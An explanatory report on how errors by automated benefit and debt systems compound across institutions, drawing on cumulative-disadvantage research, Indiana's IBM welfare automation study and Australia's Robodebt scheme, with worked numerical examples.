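# Assessing compounding downstream harms when AI agents act inside social institutions

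## How one decision leads to others, and why single tests can miss it

A downstream harm is one that a decision causes later or elsewhere, through how other people and institutions respond to it. For example, a benefit office stops a payment, and a landlord or lender then reacts to the missing money. Sociologists, criminologists and legal scholars have studied such chains for decades, mostly where human officials made the decisions. Some institutions now give parts of this work to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out several steps, such as opening records, sending notices or changing a case, with limited human direction. An institution planning to use an agent may write an impact assessment, usually before deployment. This is a structured account of whom the system may affect, how, and what the institution will do about it. The tests that inform these assessments often end at the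 first decision.

### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, a woman works part-time in a care home, rents an apartment and receives a cash benefit of $500 a month. In March she uploads a payslip to the benefit office's website. The office's software files it under the wrong case number, finds no payslip in her file and closes her case. Ending a benefit because paperwork is missing or late, without finding the person ineligible, is called a procedural termination.

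In April she pays half her rent, and the landlord adds a late fee. In May she pays the rent by skipping a credit card payment, which the card company reports to a credit bureau. She spends her free afternoons on the phone to the benefit office. (Researchers use "administrative burden" to mean the time, knowledge and stress involved in claiming, keeping or defending an entitlement.) In June a caseworker finds the payslip, restores the benefit and pays her what she missed. In August she applies for a cheaper apartment. The property manager runs a credit check, sees the missed payment and picks someone else.

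Nobody after March got a fact wrong. The woman did pay her rent late and miss the card payment, and the credit bureau's record is accurate. If the benefit office audits itself, it will count one wrong closure, corrected in three months. Such an audit is a single-step evaluation, which tests one decision at one institution and ends with that decision. It might measure the error rate, for example, or the approval rate by group. But the woman went through a cascade, a chain in which one institution's decision changes how another treats a person.

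We can blame the refused apartment on the lost payslip only if we also know the counterfactual, or what would have happened to the same person without the closure. She might have missed that card payment anyway. Whether she would have is usually the hardest thing to establish in a real case, though the author can rule it out in an invented one.

### Cumulative disadvantage

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how some scientists get special opportunities early and become prominent, while others with similar contributions stay obscure. He named this the Matthew effect, after the Gospel verse in which those who have receive more and those who have not lose even what they have. Cumulative disadvantage is the losing side of this effect, in which inequality grows over time or across linked decisions as earlier setbacks make later ones more likely or more harmful.

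The term covers two ideas, which Kurlychek and Johnson (2019) distinguish in *Cumulative Disadvantage in the American Criminal Justice System* by comparing them to credit card debt. In the first, which descends from Merton, disadvantage produces more disadvantage, the way interest makes a balance harder to clear each month. In the second, disadvantage comes from several sources, like owing money on several cards at once. Race, for instance, may affect how an official treats someone both directly and indirectly, through wealth, health, schooling and neighbourhood. The woman's late fee and damaged credit record fit the first idea because both grew out of one closure. If she is black and the property manager prefers white tenants, that preference is a separate source of disadvantage.

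Assessors need records that follow the same people from stage to stage if they are studying how harm grows over time, and statistical models of indirect and interacting effects if they are studying overlapping disadvantages.

Kurlychek and Johnson also describe how disadvantage passes from one stage to the next because later decision-makers treat an earlier decision as a signal. An arrest goes on a person's record. Prosecutors consult that record when they choose charges, and most American sentencing guidelines use criminal history as one of their two main scales. A biased arrest can therefore lengthen a sentence years later, even if the judge is fair. Credit records influence landlords' decisions in much the same way.

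A decision based on a prediction can also help cause the predicted outcome. Laufer's (2019) undergraduate thesis, *Compounding Injustice*, found evidence in Philadelphia court dockets that imprisonment itself raises the chance of later convictions, after controlling for known risk factors. If that is right, a high risk score that sends someone to prison makes a new conviction more likely, and anyone checking the score's accuracy will count that conviction as a correct prediction.

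Later decisions can also narrow a gap that earlier ones created, so an assessor can't assume that every gap widens. Some studies of American courts find that prosecutors dismiss cases against minority defendants more often than cases against white defendants. Scholars often interpret this as prosecutors throwing out weak arrests. If they are right, prosecutors' decisions partly undo the bias in arrests.

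The US National Research Council warned in a chapter of *Measuring Racial Discrimination* (2004) that measures of discrimination at one place and time "may provide very limited information" about cumulative effects. A study might find small gaps in hiring, evaluation and promotion that each look unimportant alone. The council described three ways discrimination can build up: across generations, across stages within a domain such as schooling, and across domains, as when segregated housing limits access to jobs.

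One of its examples comes from Charlotte-Mecklenburg, a school district regarded as a model of desegregation. Among pupils who had scored in the top tenth in second grade, white pupils were about four times as likely as black pupils to be in the highest English track by eighth grade, and a disparity remained after controlling for prior achievement and family background. A weaker example is that pay gaps between black and white graduates are small when employers first hire them and widen in later years. This fits the theory, but the council noted that there are other possible explanations.

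The logical case against single-step evaluation was strong well before much data supported it. The council called its own chapter "necessarily quite speculative" because hardly anyone had tried to estimate cumulative effects. It also included evidence against such effects, noting that the literacy gap between descendants of enslaved and of free black Americans closed within two generations of the Civil War. Fifteen years later, Kurlychek and Johnson still found studies of cumulative effects surprisingly rare in criminal justice, although researchers have since proposed formal ways to decompose discrimination across linked decisions.

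### Acting on an accurate record

*Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman, 2020) bears on whether the property manager did anything wrong. In it, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman argues that if an action will compound a prior injustice, that is a moral reason against taking it. In her sense, an action compounds an injustice when the actor takes the injustice, or its immediate after-effects, as a reason for acting, and the action then deepens or entrenches the harm.

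Her clearest example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her, which does raise her risk of dying. The insurer did not commit the abuse, but its pricing adds a financial harm to it. In another example, a lender worries that judging applicants by salary will hurt a man whose pay reflects racial discrimination by employers, so it switches to credit history, health and marital status. Discrimination may well have shaped all of those too, so the new model can still penalize him for having been discriminated against.

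Hellman separates this from the more familiar complaint about biased data. Sometimes injustice makes data inaccurate, as when sexist managers give good female employees poor reviews. In other cases the data are accurate, but injustice produced the facts they record. She thinks people have neglected these cases, and expects them to matter more as data collection improves. The missed card payment looks like one, if a clerical mistake by an office that owed the woman money counts as an injustice. Hellman limits her principle to injustice because she is more confident there, but she does not reject extending it to plain misfortune.

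One objection is that the actor usually cannot know where a bad record came from. Hellman replies that people always have to act on the best evidence they have, and that the strength of the reason against an action depends partly on how likely the action is to compound an injustice. This reply works well enough for broad patterns with plenty of background evidence, such as the link between sex and income, but less well for a single missed payment. The property manager sees one line on a credit report and has no grounds to suspect a benefit office. To make a difference in such a case, the principle probably has to apply to the institutions that can see the cause, here the office that lost the payslip.

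The principle is modest. Other reasons can outweigh it, and Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending it may help only people who fall just short. She also accepts that an insurer that acts on it when its rivals don't may lose customers to them, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

### Four stages at 90 per cent

To illustrate the council's point about small gaps, suppose people have to pass four stages to get something they need. At each stage, members of group A pass 50% of the time and members of group B 45% of the time, so group B's pass rate is 0.90 times group A's.

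The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's guidelines on employee selection, which date from 1978, include a rule of thumb for ratios like this (EEOC, 2024). If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate, federal agencies will generally regard that as evidence of adverse impact. Above four-fifths they generally will not, although a smaller difference can still count if it is both statistically and practically significant. A ratio of 0.90 is well above that threshold. Here is what happens to 10,000 people from each group.

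| After stage | Group A remaining | Group B remaining | Ratio of B to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 4,500 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2,500 | 2,025 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 1,250 | 911 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 625 | 410 | 0.66 |

The overall ratio is 0.9 to the fourth power, or about 0.66, well below four-fifths. This calculation assumes that a person must pass all four stages and that the stages are independent, so that passing one does not change the odds at the next. If the same people pass every time instead, 50% of group A and 45% of group B pass all four stages, and the ratio stays at 0.90. Many real chains probably fall between these two cases. An assessor who follows the same people, and measures each pass rate only among those who reached that stage, can multiply the rates without assuming independence. A later stage can also reduce the disparity, like the prosecutors who drop weak arrests. If group B passed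 the fourth stage at 55%, the overall ratio would rise to about 0.80.

Whether anyone finds the combined effect also depends on who runs the stages. If all four belong to one employer filling one job, the EEOC's guidelines start with the total selection process, which will show the 0.66. The guidelines then call for examining the individual components, each of which will show 0.90. If the stages belong to a benefit office, a lender, a landlord and an employer, nobody is responsible for calculating the total.

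The rule may not last. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion that the guidelines are unlawful and unconstitutional, and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from federal hiring regulations. The National Law Review reported that the EEOC's agenda projected a final rescission in November 2026, which would take effect in January 2027 and would not change other agencies' use of the guidelines. By October, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

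Rescission would not change the arithmetic or repeal the Civil Rights Act's ban on employment practices with an unjustified disparate impact. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, the commission's former chair, Burrows (2026), calls traditional civil rights law one of the few existing tools for holding automated hiring systems to account.

### What a single test leaves out

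A single-step evaluation can miss at least four kinds of harm, and distinguishing them helps because each requires different evidence.

The table shows accumulation over stages, in which several small gaps multiply into a large one. Finding it requires combining the results of all the stages.

When a closed benefit case turned into a credit problem, the harm spread to another institution. *Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2023), a review of 172 articles and frameworks on the subject, starts from the observation that harms can "travel through social systems" beyond a system's technical limits. The benefit office holds no data on its clients' credit cards, so even a perfect audit of its own files would not reveal the credit problem.

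Harm can also persist after an error is corrected. The caseworker restored the woman's benefit in June, but the missed payment was still on her credit record in August. An office that stops tracking an error when it repays the money will understate how long the harm lasted.

Using the same numbers, suppose four employers each pass 50% of group A and 45% of group B, and an applicant needs only one of them to say yes. If their screens are independent, about 94% of group A and 91% of group B pass at least one. If all four buy the same screening product and it returns the same answer each time, only 50% of group A and 45% of group B pass any. The share rejected by all four rises from 6% to 50% in group A, and from 9% to 55% in group B. Researchers call this outcome homogenization, meaning that the same people are refused everywhere because many institutions use the same or similar systems. Each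 employer's own test gives a ratio of 0.90 in both cases, so testing employers separately does not reveal the difference.

Errors can spread from one decision to others without an AI agent. A clerk can misfile a payslip, and credit bureaus passed on damaging information long before machine learning. But an agent can act on a finding as well as produce one. A conventional fraud model gives a caseworker a score, and the caseworker decides whether to act on it. An agent with the same information and enough authority can close the case, send the notice, calculate an overpayment and begin garnishment, which means taking a debt directly from wages or tax refunds. If the model and the agent are wrong equally often, with the same number of false positives (people wrongly flagged as owing money, committing fraud or being ineligible), a test of accuracy will rate them the same. But a caseworker may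 still be able to catch the model's error before it leads to a debt, while the agent may have already imposed the debt by the time a human opens the file. An agent could undo its steps just as fast, by reopening the case, cancelling the debt and notifying the credit bureau, if somebody has given it those powers and a way to learn that it was wrong.

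## Indiana's automated welfare offices: a measured effect on three programmes

The woman with the lost payslip is invented, but Indiana's welfare system lost nearly 283,000 documents between 2007 and early 2009, and people lost benefits because of it. The state had handed much of the work to IBM, then stopped the rollout when about two-thirds of its counties were on the new system. Because of this unplanned split, economists can estimate what would have happened without the change, which is rarely possible after an administrative failure.

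### What IBM took over

In 2006 Governor Mitch Daniels called Indiana's welfare system "plagued by high error rates, fraud, wasted dollars", and that December the state awarded IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernize it. The contract covered SNAP (food aid), TANF (cash aid for poor families with children) and Medicaid (health cover for people on low incomes). In the main study of what followed, *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, Wu and Meyer (2023) note that Indiana's SNAP error rate was only slightly above the national average at the time.

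Under the old system, a local caseworker had a list of families, met them in person and guided them through their applications. Automation replaced this with applications online or by phone. About 1,500 of the welfare agency's 2,200 employees moved to IBM's call centres, where a computer queue assigned tasks from across the state and callers got a different operator each time. State officials still made the final decisions on eligibility.

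Indiana's system was process automation, not AI. People did the work using web forms, scanned documents and a task queue, and the system had little in common with the AI agents that benefit offices are now starting to use.

The damage began with how the system handled paperwork. Staff often assumed that a mistake on a form was the client's fault and treated it as a refusal to cooperate. The notices that followed did not specify the mistake. IBM also wanted every record in electronic form, so clients had to resubmit documents that the state already held on paper, and one missing document could be enough for a denial. One woman missed an interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer. She phoned to explain, but lost her Medicaid anyway, and then her SNAP. (Her story comes from the state's lawsuit against IBM, so the party telling it wanted IBM to look bad.)

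Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denials just to make their processing times look better. Denied applicants could reapply or appeal, but either could take months. A check on timeliness alone would have counted these cases as successes.

Indiana ended the contract in December 2009, and each side sued the other. The state's Supreme Court held that IBM had materially breached the contract, judging by the contract's own performance standards, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Justices*. The trial court then put the state's damages at $128 million, less about $49.5 million in offsets for IBM (Justice David, 2019, *Int’l Bus. Machines Corp. v. State*). These damages cover the state's losses and don't measure what people who had relied on the benefits lost through the closures.

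### Comparing the counties

IBM's system reached 12 counties in October 2007, another 27 in March 2008 and 20 more that May. When Indiana halted the expansion in January 2009, 59 of its 92 counties, with 48% of the caseload, had switched.

Wu and Meyer used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in enrolment in the automated counties with the change in counties that kept their caseworkers. Comparing enrolment before and after the switch in the automated counties alone would be misleading, because a recession was pushing more people to apply for help. Comparing the two groups at a single date would also mislead, because the automated counties were poorer and more rural to begin with. If, for example, enrolment rose 10% in counties that kept their caseworkers and fell 5% in counties that lost them, the estimated effect of automation would be a fall of about 15 percentage points,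 which is larger than the 5% fall in the automated counties' raw count.

Their basic equation, in simplified form, is:

log(enrolment) = county effect + month effect + β × automated + controls + error

The county effect accounts for lasting differences between counties, and the month effect accounts for anything that affected the whole state at once. "Automated" is 1 once a county has switched and 0 otherwise, so β is the estimated effect of switching. The controls cover population and its make-up by race, sex and age.

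These estimates assume parallel trends, meaning that without IBM, enrolment in the two groups of counties would have kept moving in step. Nobody can observe that directly, but Wu and Meyer offer a good deal of indirect support for it. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved together for 18 years, through booms and recessions, and their unemployment rates stayed on similar paths after the switch. Adding border counties in neighbouring states to the comparison barely changed the SNAP result. Wu and Meyer left out Indiana's two most populous counties, which contain Indianapolis and part of the Chicago area, because they were poor matches for the rest.

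Another estimate compares Indiana with a stand-in built from other states, mainly Ohio, Utah, Wisconsin and Kentucky. At the worst point, SNAP enrolment in Indiana was about 10% below the stand-in. That is somewhat more than the county estimates would imply for the whole state (a 15% fall across 48% of the caseload is about 7%), but both methods find a similar kind of drop.

### How many people were missing

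Wu and Meyer linked state records on nearly 3 million recipients to federal tax records. The table shows how far enrolment in the automated counties fell relative to the other counties. The last column shows the fall six years after the rollout, which was four years after the system ended.

| Programme | One year after rollout | Average over three years | Six years after rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
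| SNAP | −15% | −10% | −3%, not statistically significant |
| TANF | −24% | −19% | No remaining gap |
| Medicaid | −4% | −3% | −2% |

TANF probably recovered because its recipients turn over quickly. Indiana limits adults to 24 months of it, so most of the people on TANF during the IBM years would have left by then anyway. Medicaid had the smallest initial drop, but about half of it remained after six years.

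The lasting Medicaid gap is the most interesting result for studying persistent harm, but it is also the least certain. The main estimates allow for shocks that persist within a county but not for shocks that neighbouring counties may have shared, which matter because IBM switched counties over in regional blocks. When Wu and Meyer allowed for shared shocks, the three-year effects on SNAP and TANF remained significant at the 10% level, but the Medicaid effect did not. Over six years, only the SNAP effect remained significant.

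Programmes that IBM never ran give a second reason for caution. Enrolment in Social Security and Medicare barely differed between the two groups of counties, as it should if the method works. But enrolment in Supplemental Security Income (SSI), a federal benefit for poor people who are elderly or disabled, fell by a statistically significant 2–3% in the automated counties. Wu and Meyer suggest that people had been hearing about other programmes from their caseworkers. If so, the harm spread beyond the three programmes. Alternatively, enrolment in the two groups may have been diverging for some unrelated reason. A divergence of that size could account for most of the Medicaid gap, but not for the much larger drops in SNAP and TANF.

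### Who was missing

Before the switch to automation, about 5.9% of SNAP recipients in the affected counties left the programme each month. Automation raised that rate by about 0.7 percentage points, an increase of roughly one-eighth. It also cut the rate at which other residents joined by about 6%, which further reduced enrolment.

The rate at which people left Medicaid hardly changed, but the rate at which they joined fell by about 7%. Most of the people missing from Medicaid had therefore never got onto it, so an audit of closed cases would not have found them.

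The programmes differed in how often recipients had to recertify, or prove that they still qualified. Each recertification gave the system another chance to lose their paperwork. TANF recipients recertified every six months and also had to report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically recertified once a year. To check whether this mattered, Wu and Meyer looked at about 31,500 people who were receiving all three benefits just before the rollout. Over the next three years, automation reduced this group's TANF enrolment by about 10% and its SNAP enrolment by 4.5%, with no clear effect on its Medicaid enrolment. Since these were the same people, differences between the programmes' clients cannot explain the pattern.

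Economists disagree about whom such burdens keep out. One theory is that a tedious application deters people who don't need the money much, leaving more for those who do. The other is that the neediest people are least able to cope with paperwork, so they drop out first. Wu and Meyer found evidence for both, at different stages.

The researchers measured need partly with tax records from 2007 and earlier, which the new system could not have affected. After automation, people joining SNAP had incomes 8.9% lower than the comparison predicts and were more likely to have a disabled person in the household, so the people who had stopped joining were the better-off ones. But people leaving SNAP were also 7.9% poorer than the comparison predicts, more likely to have a disabled household member, and had been on the programme longer. The system was therefore pushing out needier people at recertification.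 The results for TANF and Medicaid are mostly in the same direction but noisier.

Someone who looked only at the people still on SNAP would have missed this, because their incomes were 2.8% lower than the comparison predicts, which looks like a small improvement in targeting. An invented example shows how that can happen. A programme starts the year with 500 needier and 500 less needy recipients.

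| | Needier | Less needy | Needier share |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary year** | | | |
| Join | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Leave | 100 | 200 | 33% |
| Enrolled at the end | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| **Year with new burdens** | | | |
| Join | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| Leave | 140 | 220 | 39% |
| Enrolled at the end | 450 | 390 | 54% |

The needier share of recipients rises from 50% to 54% only because so many less needy people never joined. An official could truthfully report that the programme now concentrates on people in greater need, even though 40 more of them lost a benefit they already had.

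Wu and Meyer's explanation is that burdens remove both the people who need the least help and those who need the most, but at different stages. People who need little help are common among first-time applicants, while those who need the most tend to stay on a programme and face recertification repeatedly.

Homonoff and Somerville (2021), in *Program Recertification Costs*, studied the second stage more closely, using the dates that SNAP recipients were given for their recertification interviews. Later dates, which leave less time to reschedule a missed interview, cut the success rate by 22%. The date would have made no difference if everyone who failed to recertify were ineligible. The people who lost SNAP this way were, on average, as needy as other participants. Most soon returned, though a quarter stayed off for over a year. This is good evidence that procedural terminations remove eligible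 people even without a failed IT project.

### What the enrolment figures leave open

The 15% fall in SNAP enrolment includes wrongful closures, correct closures and people who never applied, so it is not the share of recipients who were wrongly cut off. Some of the people missing from the rolls were probably ineligible, since SNAP overpayments fell sharply in Indiana after 2008 compared with the rest of the country. Wu and Meyer argue that the wrongful losses fell mainly on needier people, which seems likely, but they inferred this from people's characteristics and did not review individual cases.

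The study also doesn't isolate the effect of automation, because Indiana outsourced the work, removed people's caseworkers, made them resubmit documents and sent them to overloaded call centres at about the same time. A better-run online system might have had a much smaller effect, or even raised enrolment.

The study also covers only one state, around the time of a recession, when a surge in applications would have strained any office. The recession can't explain all of the decline, because SNAP receipt in the first 12 counties fell by 10% within six months of the October 2007 switch, while the surge came mostly with the later waves. Results also varied a lot within Indiana. Over three years, the drop in SNAP enrolment was about 8 points larger in high-poverty counties than in otherwise similar ones, and the counties that switched first did worse than those that switched later. The later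 counties may have had time to prepare, but they also spent less time on the system before the contract ended.

The study's biggest gap is that it ends at enrolment, so it can't show whether anyone who lost SNAP or Medicaid went into debt, went without treatment or lost a home. Wu planned to study what happened to people afterwards. Equitable Growth's *The impacts of welfare cuts on well-being during the Great Recession* (2020) describes a $15,000 grant to follow the earnings, financial solvency and health of people removed from the programmes. Wu's research poster in *Welfare Cuts and Well-Being* added homelessness, migration and the later incomes of recipients' children to the plan.

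As of November 2026, the enrolment study was on the *Forthcoming Articles* list of American Economic Journal: Economic Policy, which means that the journal had accepted it but not yet put it in an issue. The January 2025 CV of Wu (2025) lists the grant and a second one for research on enrolment and well-being in Indiana, but no paper on what happened to the people who lost their benefits.

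## Australia's Robodebt: from averaged income to debt collection

The Indiana study counted the people missing from benefit programmes but did not follow them afterwards. We know much more about what happened to people under Australia's Robodebt scheme, because a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, heard from them. But Robodebt has no comparison group like the Indiana counties that kept their caseworkers, so it is harder to say what would have happened to the people affected without the scheme.

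Robodebt is the popular name for a debt recovery programme that the Australian government ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. It targeted current and past recipients of benefits from Centrelink, a government agency. Its errors left people owing money, as did those in Michigan's unemployment fraud system and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, whereas Indiana's errors mostly took benefits away. The process was automated, but the calculation was simple division and involved no AI.

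### How averaging produced a debt

Centrelink recipients reported their earnings every fortnight, and their benefit for that fortnight depended on the amount. Under Robodebt, the government took each person's annual income from tax office records, spread it evenly over the fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported. This method is known as income averaging. If the averaged figure was higher, the person had to explain the gap. The government recorded a debt against anyone who did not explain it well enough.

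In this example, the figures are invented and the benefit rule is simplified. A casual worker earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, the first half of the Australian tax year, and claims nothing. From January to June she has no work, correctly reports no income and receives the full benefit of A$550 a fortnight. The benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 in a fortnight. Her income for the year is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 over 26 fortnights.

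| January to June, per fortnight | Actual income | Averaged income |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings | $0 | $1,000 |
| Benefit due | $550 | $125 |
| Benefit paid | $550 | $550 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $425 |

Over 13 fortnights the apparent overpayment comes to $5,525, about three-quarters of all the benefit she received. She owes none of it.

The tax office's figure and her reports were both correct. But someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight of the year, claimed the same benefit from January to June and reported no income would have been overpaid $5,525. The government would hold identical records on both people, so it could not tell which of them had been overpaid without finding out when each had earned the money.

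Mistakes like this would be systematic, because people tend to claim benefits when they are short of work, and averaging moves income from the months when they were working into the months when they were claiming.

The scheme left recipients to check the timing. Townsend, quoted in LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, says it "effectively shifted the onus for proving whether debt existed" from Centrelink to the people it paid. Someone who had moved house, lost old payslips or not understood the letter could end up with the same debt as someone who had hidden income. Staff in Indiana had also treated missing paperwork as evidence about the person.

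The government has since accepted that debts based solely on averaging had no proper legal basis. It asserted at least $1.763 billion in unlawful debts against about 433,000 people and collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court judgment of Beach (2026), *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*. On average, it asserted about $4,100 per person and collected about $2,000 from each person who paid. Some reports give a figure of 526,000 people, with roughly the same total debt.

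### From the letter to the bank account

According to the Royal Commission's description, which Self-Employed Australia reproduces, the government collected debts from current benefit recipients by deducting money from their payments. Former recipients had to agree to a repayment plan. If they did not respond, the government could bring in debt collectors and garnish their tax refunds.

Private collection firms made some of this worse. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Government Debt Collection After Robodebt*, a Senate committee heard that some firms made repeated, threatening phone calls and threatened to seize people's assets or garnish their wages, though they had no power to do either.

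Felicity Button, who had received student benefits while training as a nurse, told her story in SBS News' *$548.5 million*. In September 2016 she got a letter saying she owed a debt, and when she queried it, Centrelink could not properly explain it. After nearly a year of correspondence, she was on a plan to repay $20 a week. In September 2017 she took her baby daughter to the doctor, and her card was declined. A debt collector had withdrawn $11,571 from her bank account, which would have taken 11 years to repay under her plan. She eventually got the money back.

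The Commission found that people "took out loans, depleted their superannuation [retirement savings], or used credit cards" to pay, as quoted in Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare*. This spread the harm beyond Centrelink, because someone who borrows to pay a false debt still owes the bank after the government admits its mistake. The finding is credible, since the Commission took evidence from people affected, but we don't know how many of the 381,000 borrowed, or how many of those would have had to borrow anyway.

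### The deaths

The Commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had died by suicide. Information Age reports that the debts are known to have contributed to both deaths, and that the Commission was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". The link between the scheme and some deaths is an official finding as well as a belief held by families. The Commission's report refers to people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them", in a passage that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese read out (Coade, 2023).

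In an online petition, *Demand justice and fair compensation for Robodebt victims*, Jarrad Madgwick's mother attributes his death in 2019 to a debt notice. She writes that the government both raised and waived the debt after she had reported his death, then used the waiver as a reason to exclude her from a class action. She also writes that the scheme harmed thousands of people, some of them fatally. This is a campaigner's claim about the whole scheme, and it is much broader than the Commission's finding about particular deaths.

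This evidence is not enough to determine how many suicides the scheme caused. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a count of people who died after receiving a notice would include some who would have died without one. Estimating the scheme's effect would require comparing death rates between people who received notices and similar people who did not.

### What officials counted and what they had been told

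The government expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. According to Eureka Street's *Robodebt anatomy of a scandal*, the scheme ended up costing $565.2 million.

Officials commissioned Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, to report on the accuracy of the tax office's data, including error rates. Data61 began the report in February 2017, but the Commission considered it of limited use because officials had accidentally supplied faulty data, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. Even a perfect check of annual totals would have missed the main problem, because the casual worker's total was correct.

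Officials warned about averaging before the scheme started. In late 2014 the Department of Human Services, which ran Centrelink, suggested averaging to the Department of Social Services, which handled benefit policy. Lawyers at Social Services pointed out that the law required the use of actual fortnightly income, so averaging might not comply with it. Policy staff there added that the resulting debts might be wrong.

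According to the Commission's account, which Beach quotes, ministers received a paper in February 2015 noting that the plan would need a change in the law. By 3 March, a draft proposal for Cabinet stated that no legal change was needed. The draft did not mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. The Commission found that Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why the advice had apparently been reversed.

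More warnings followed once the scheme was running. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed Centrelink's decisions, rejected averaging in numerous cases. In February 2017 an employee emailed the head of Human Services about a "very dramatic change" in how staff assessed income and calculated debts, because she feared her boss was being misled. The Commission concluded that by the beginning of 2017 the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent, and that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised it then. The scheme continued for almost three more years. The Commissioner found it disheartening that the tribunal, the ombudsman, the privacy regulator and the office overseeing government legal work had all failed to hinder it, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023).

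Most of these warnings concerned whether the scheme was lawful. Lawfulness mattered a great deal, but it would not have prevented the harm by itself. Parliament could have changed the law to permit averaging, and the casual worker would then have lawfully owed $5,525 because of income she did not have in those fortnights.

Officials largely did not ask what people would do when they received a demand they could not disprove, including how many would pay a debt they didn't owe, where they would find the money, and what would happen to those who had none. The Commissioner remarked on how little thought officials had given to the effects on recipients. Her report, as quoted in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*, found that the government launched the scheme with "little to no regard" for the people it would affect.

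Rhys Cauzzo, 28, died in January 2017 while the government was pursuing him for Centrelink debts. His death gave officials an obvious reason to ask what the debts were doing to people. AAP's *Minister officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* describes how senior officials instead tried to distance his death from the department's processes. The human services minister, Alan Tudge, wrote to Cauzzo's mother that the department had handled the case "appropriately, professionally and sensitively". The Commission saw the officials' response as part of a wider effort to control the public story. But even an honest review of whether staff had followed procedure would have been a single-step evaluation, which could have cleared everyone involved without examining the debts' effects on people.

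The chief executive of Suicide Prevention Australia argued in the charity's *Media statement royal commission into the robodebt scheme* that public servants should warn ministers about risks to people's lives as well as about illegality. Several of the Commission's 57 recommendations would also reveal such effects earlier. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Services Australia, Centrelink's current parent agency, identify the vulnerable groups that a compliance programme might affect and plan how to treat them. It also recommended pausing recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless the law expressly allows it to continue. The pause would probably have limited the damage more, because it doesn't depend on anyone predicting the harm correctly, but it protects only people who manage to lodge a dispute.

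### Refunds, interest and compensation

News reports give very different figures for what the government has paid, partly because they add together different kinds of money.

| Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|
| $1.763 billion | Debts the government asserted unlawfully |
| About $751 million | The part of those debts that it collected |
| $112 million | First class action settlement, paid in 2022 |
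| $475 million | Compensation under the second settlement, agreed in September 2025 |

In May 2020 the government announced that it would refund what it had collected on debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and it also cancelled the debts. The refunds only returned money that was never the government's, so neither step compensated anyone for what had happened in the meantime.

The first settlement compensated people only in a narrow sense. Services Australia told recipients in *Robodebt class action settlement* (2022) that people who had repaid more, and had been without the money for longer, would get larger payments. It calculated simple interest for each day and then added a further amount. More than half of recipients got less than $300 and a quarter got less than $50, according to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*.

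Suppose the casual worker paid the $5,525 with a credit card charging 20% a year and got a refund two years later. Simple interest on the refund, at a hypothetical 4% a year, would give her $442. The card would have cost her $2,210 in interest if she had paid only the interest. Paying everyone a standard rate assumes they took the money from savings, which people on benefits often don't have.

The $1.2 billion in headlines about the 2020 settlement consisted of $721 million in refunds already announced, $398 million in dropped debts and the $112 million, according to nestegg's *Robodebt class action settles for $1.2bn*. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that Robodebt has cost the government more than $2.4 billion. This seems to be the sum of all the asserted debts, the $112 million from the first settlement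 and the full $548.5 million of the second, including legal and administrative costs. If so, about $1 billion of it is money that people never paid and the government was never owed.

In 2024 two members of the original class action applied to appeal against the first settlement, using documents that the Royal Commission had made public. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have had to show, roughly, that officials knew the scheme was unlawful and likely to hurt people, or were recklessly indifferent to both. The government agreed to a second settlement without admitting liability, so no court has ruled on the claim.

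Justice Jonathan Beach approved the $475 million settlement on 23 June 2026. He allowed the company that funded the case $35 million, about half of what it wanted, and the company has challenged that decision, as Caulfield (2026) reported in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. If his order stands, around $440 million will be left for some 125,000 registered claimants, an average of about $3,500 each.

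Claimants can choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, as of 21 October 2026 the law firm running the settlement expected to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027. It expected to start paying individually assessed claims in mid-2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

The compensation could itself have reduced people's current benefits. Parliament passed a bill in September 2026 to prevent this, and recipients do not have to report the payment as income. But Services Australia still tells them to report changes in their bank balances and assets, which can affect their benefits.

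### Which losses people can claim for

Unlike the first settlement, the second covers downstream losses. Someone who paid a false debt can take a fixed $1,750 without further proof. If the government collected nothing from someone, or no more than they turned out to owe, that person can take $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them some loss. The remaining compensation depends on individual assessment.

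| Loss | What the claimant has to show | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Further financial loss | The debt materially contributed to it | No set cap |
| Distress and inconvenience | It followed from a financial loss or physical harm | $20,000 |
| Psychiatric illness or other injury | Supporting material from a medical practitioner | $50,000 |
| Aggravated damages | The way the government asserted the debt made the harm worse | No set cap |
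| Funeral costs, for an estate | The debt materially contributed to the death | Reasonable costs |

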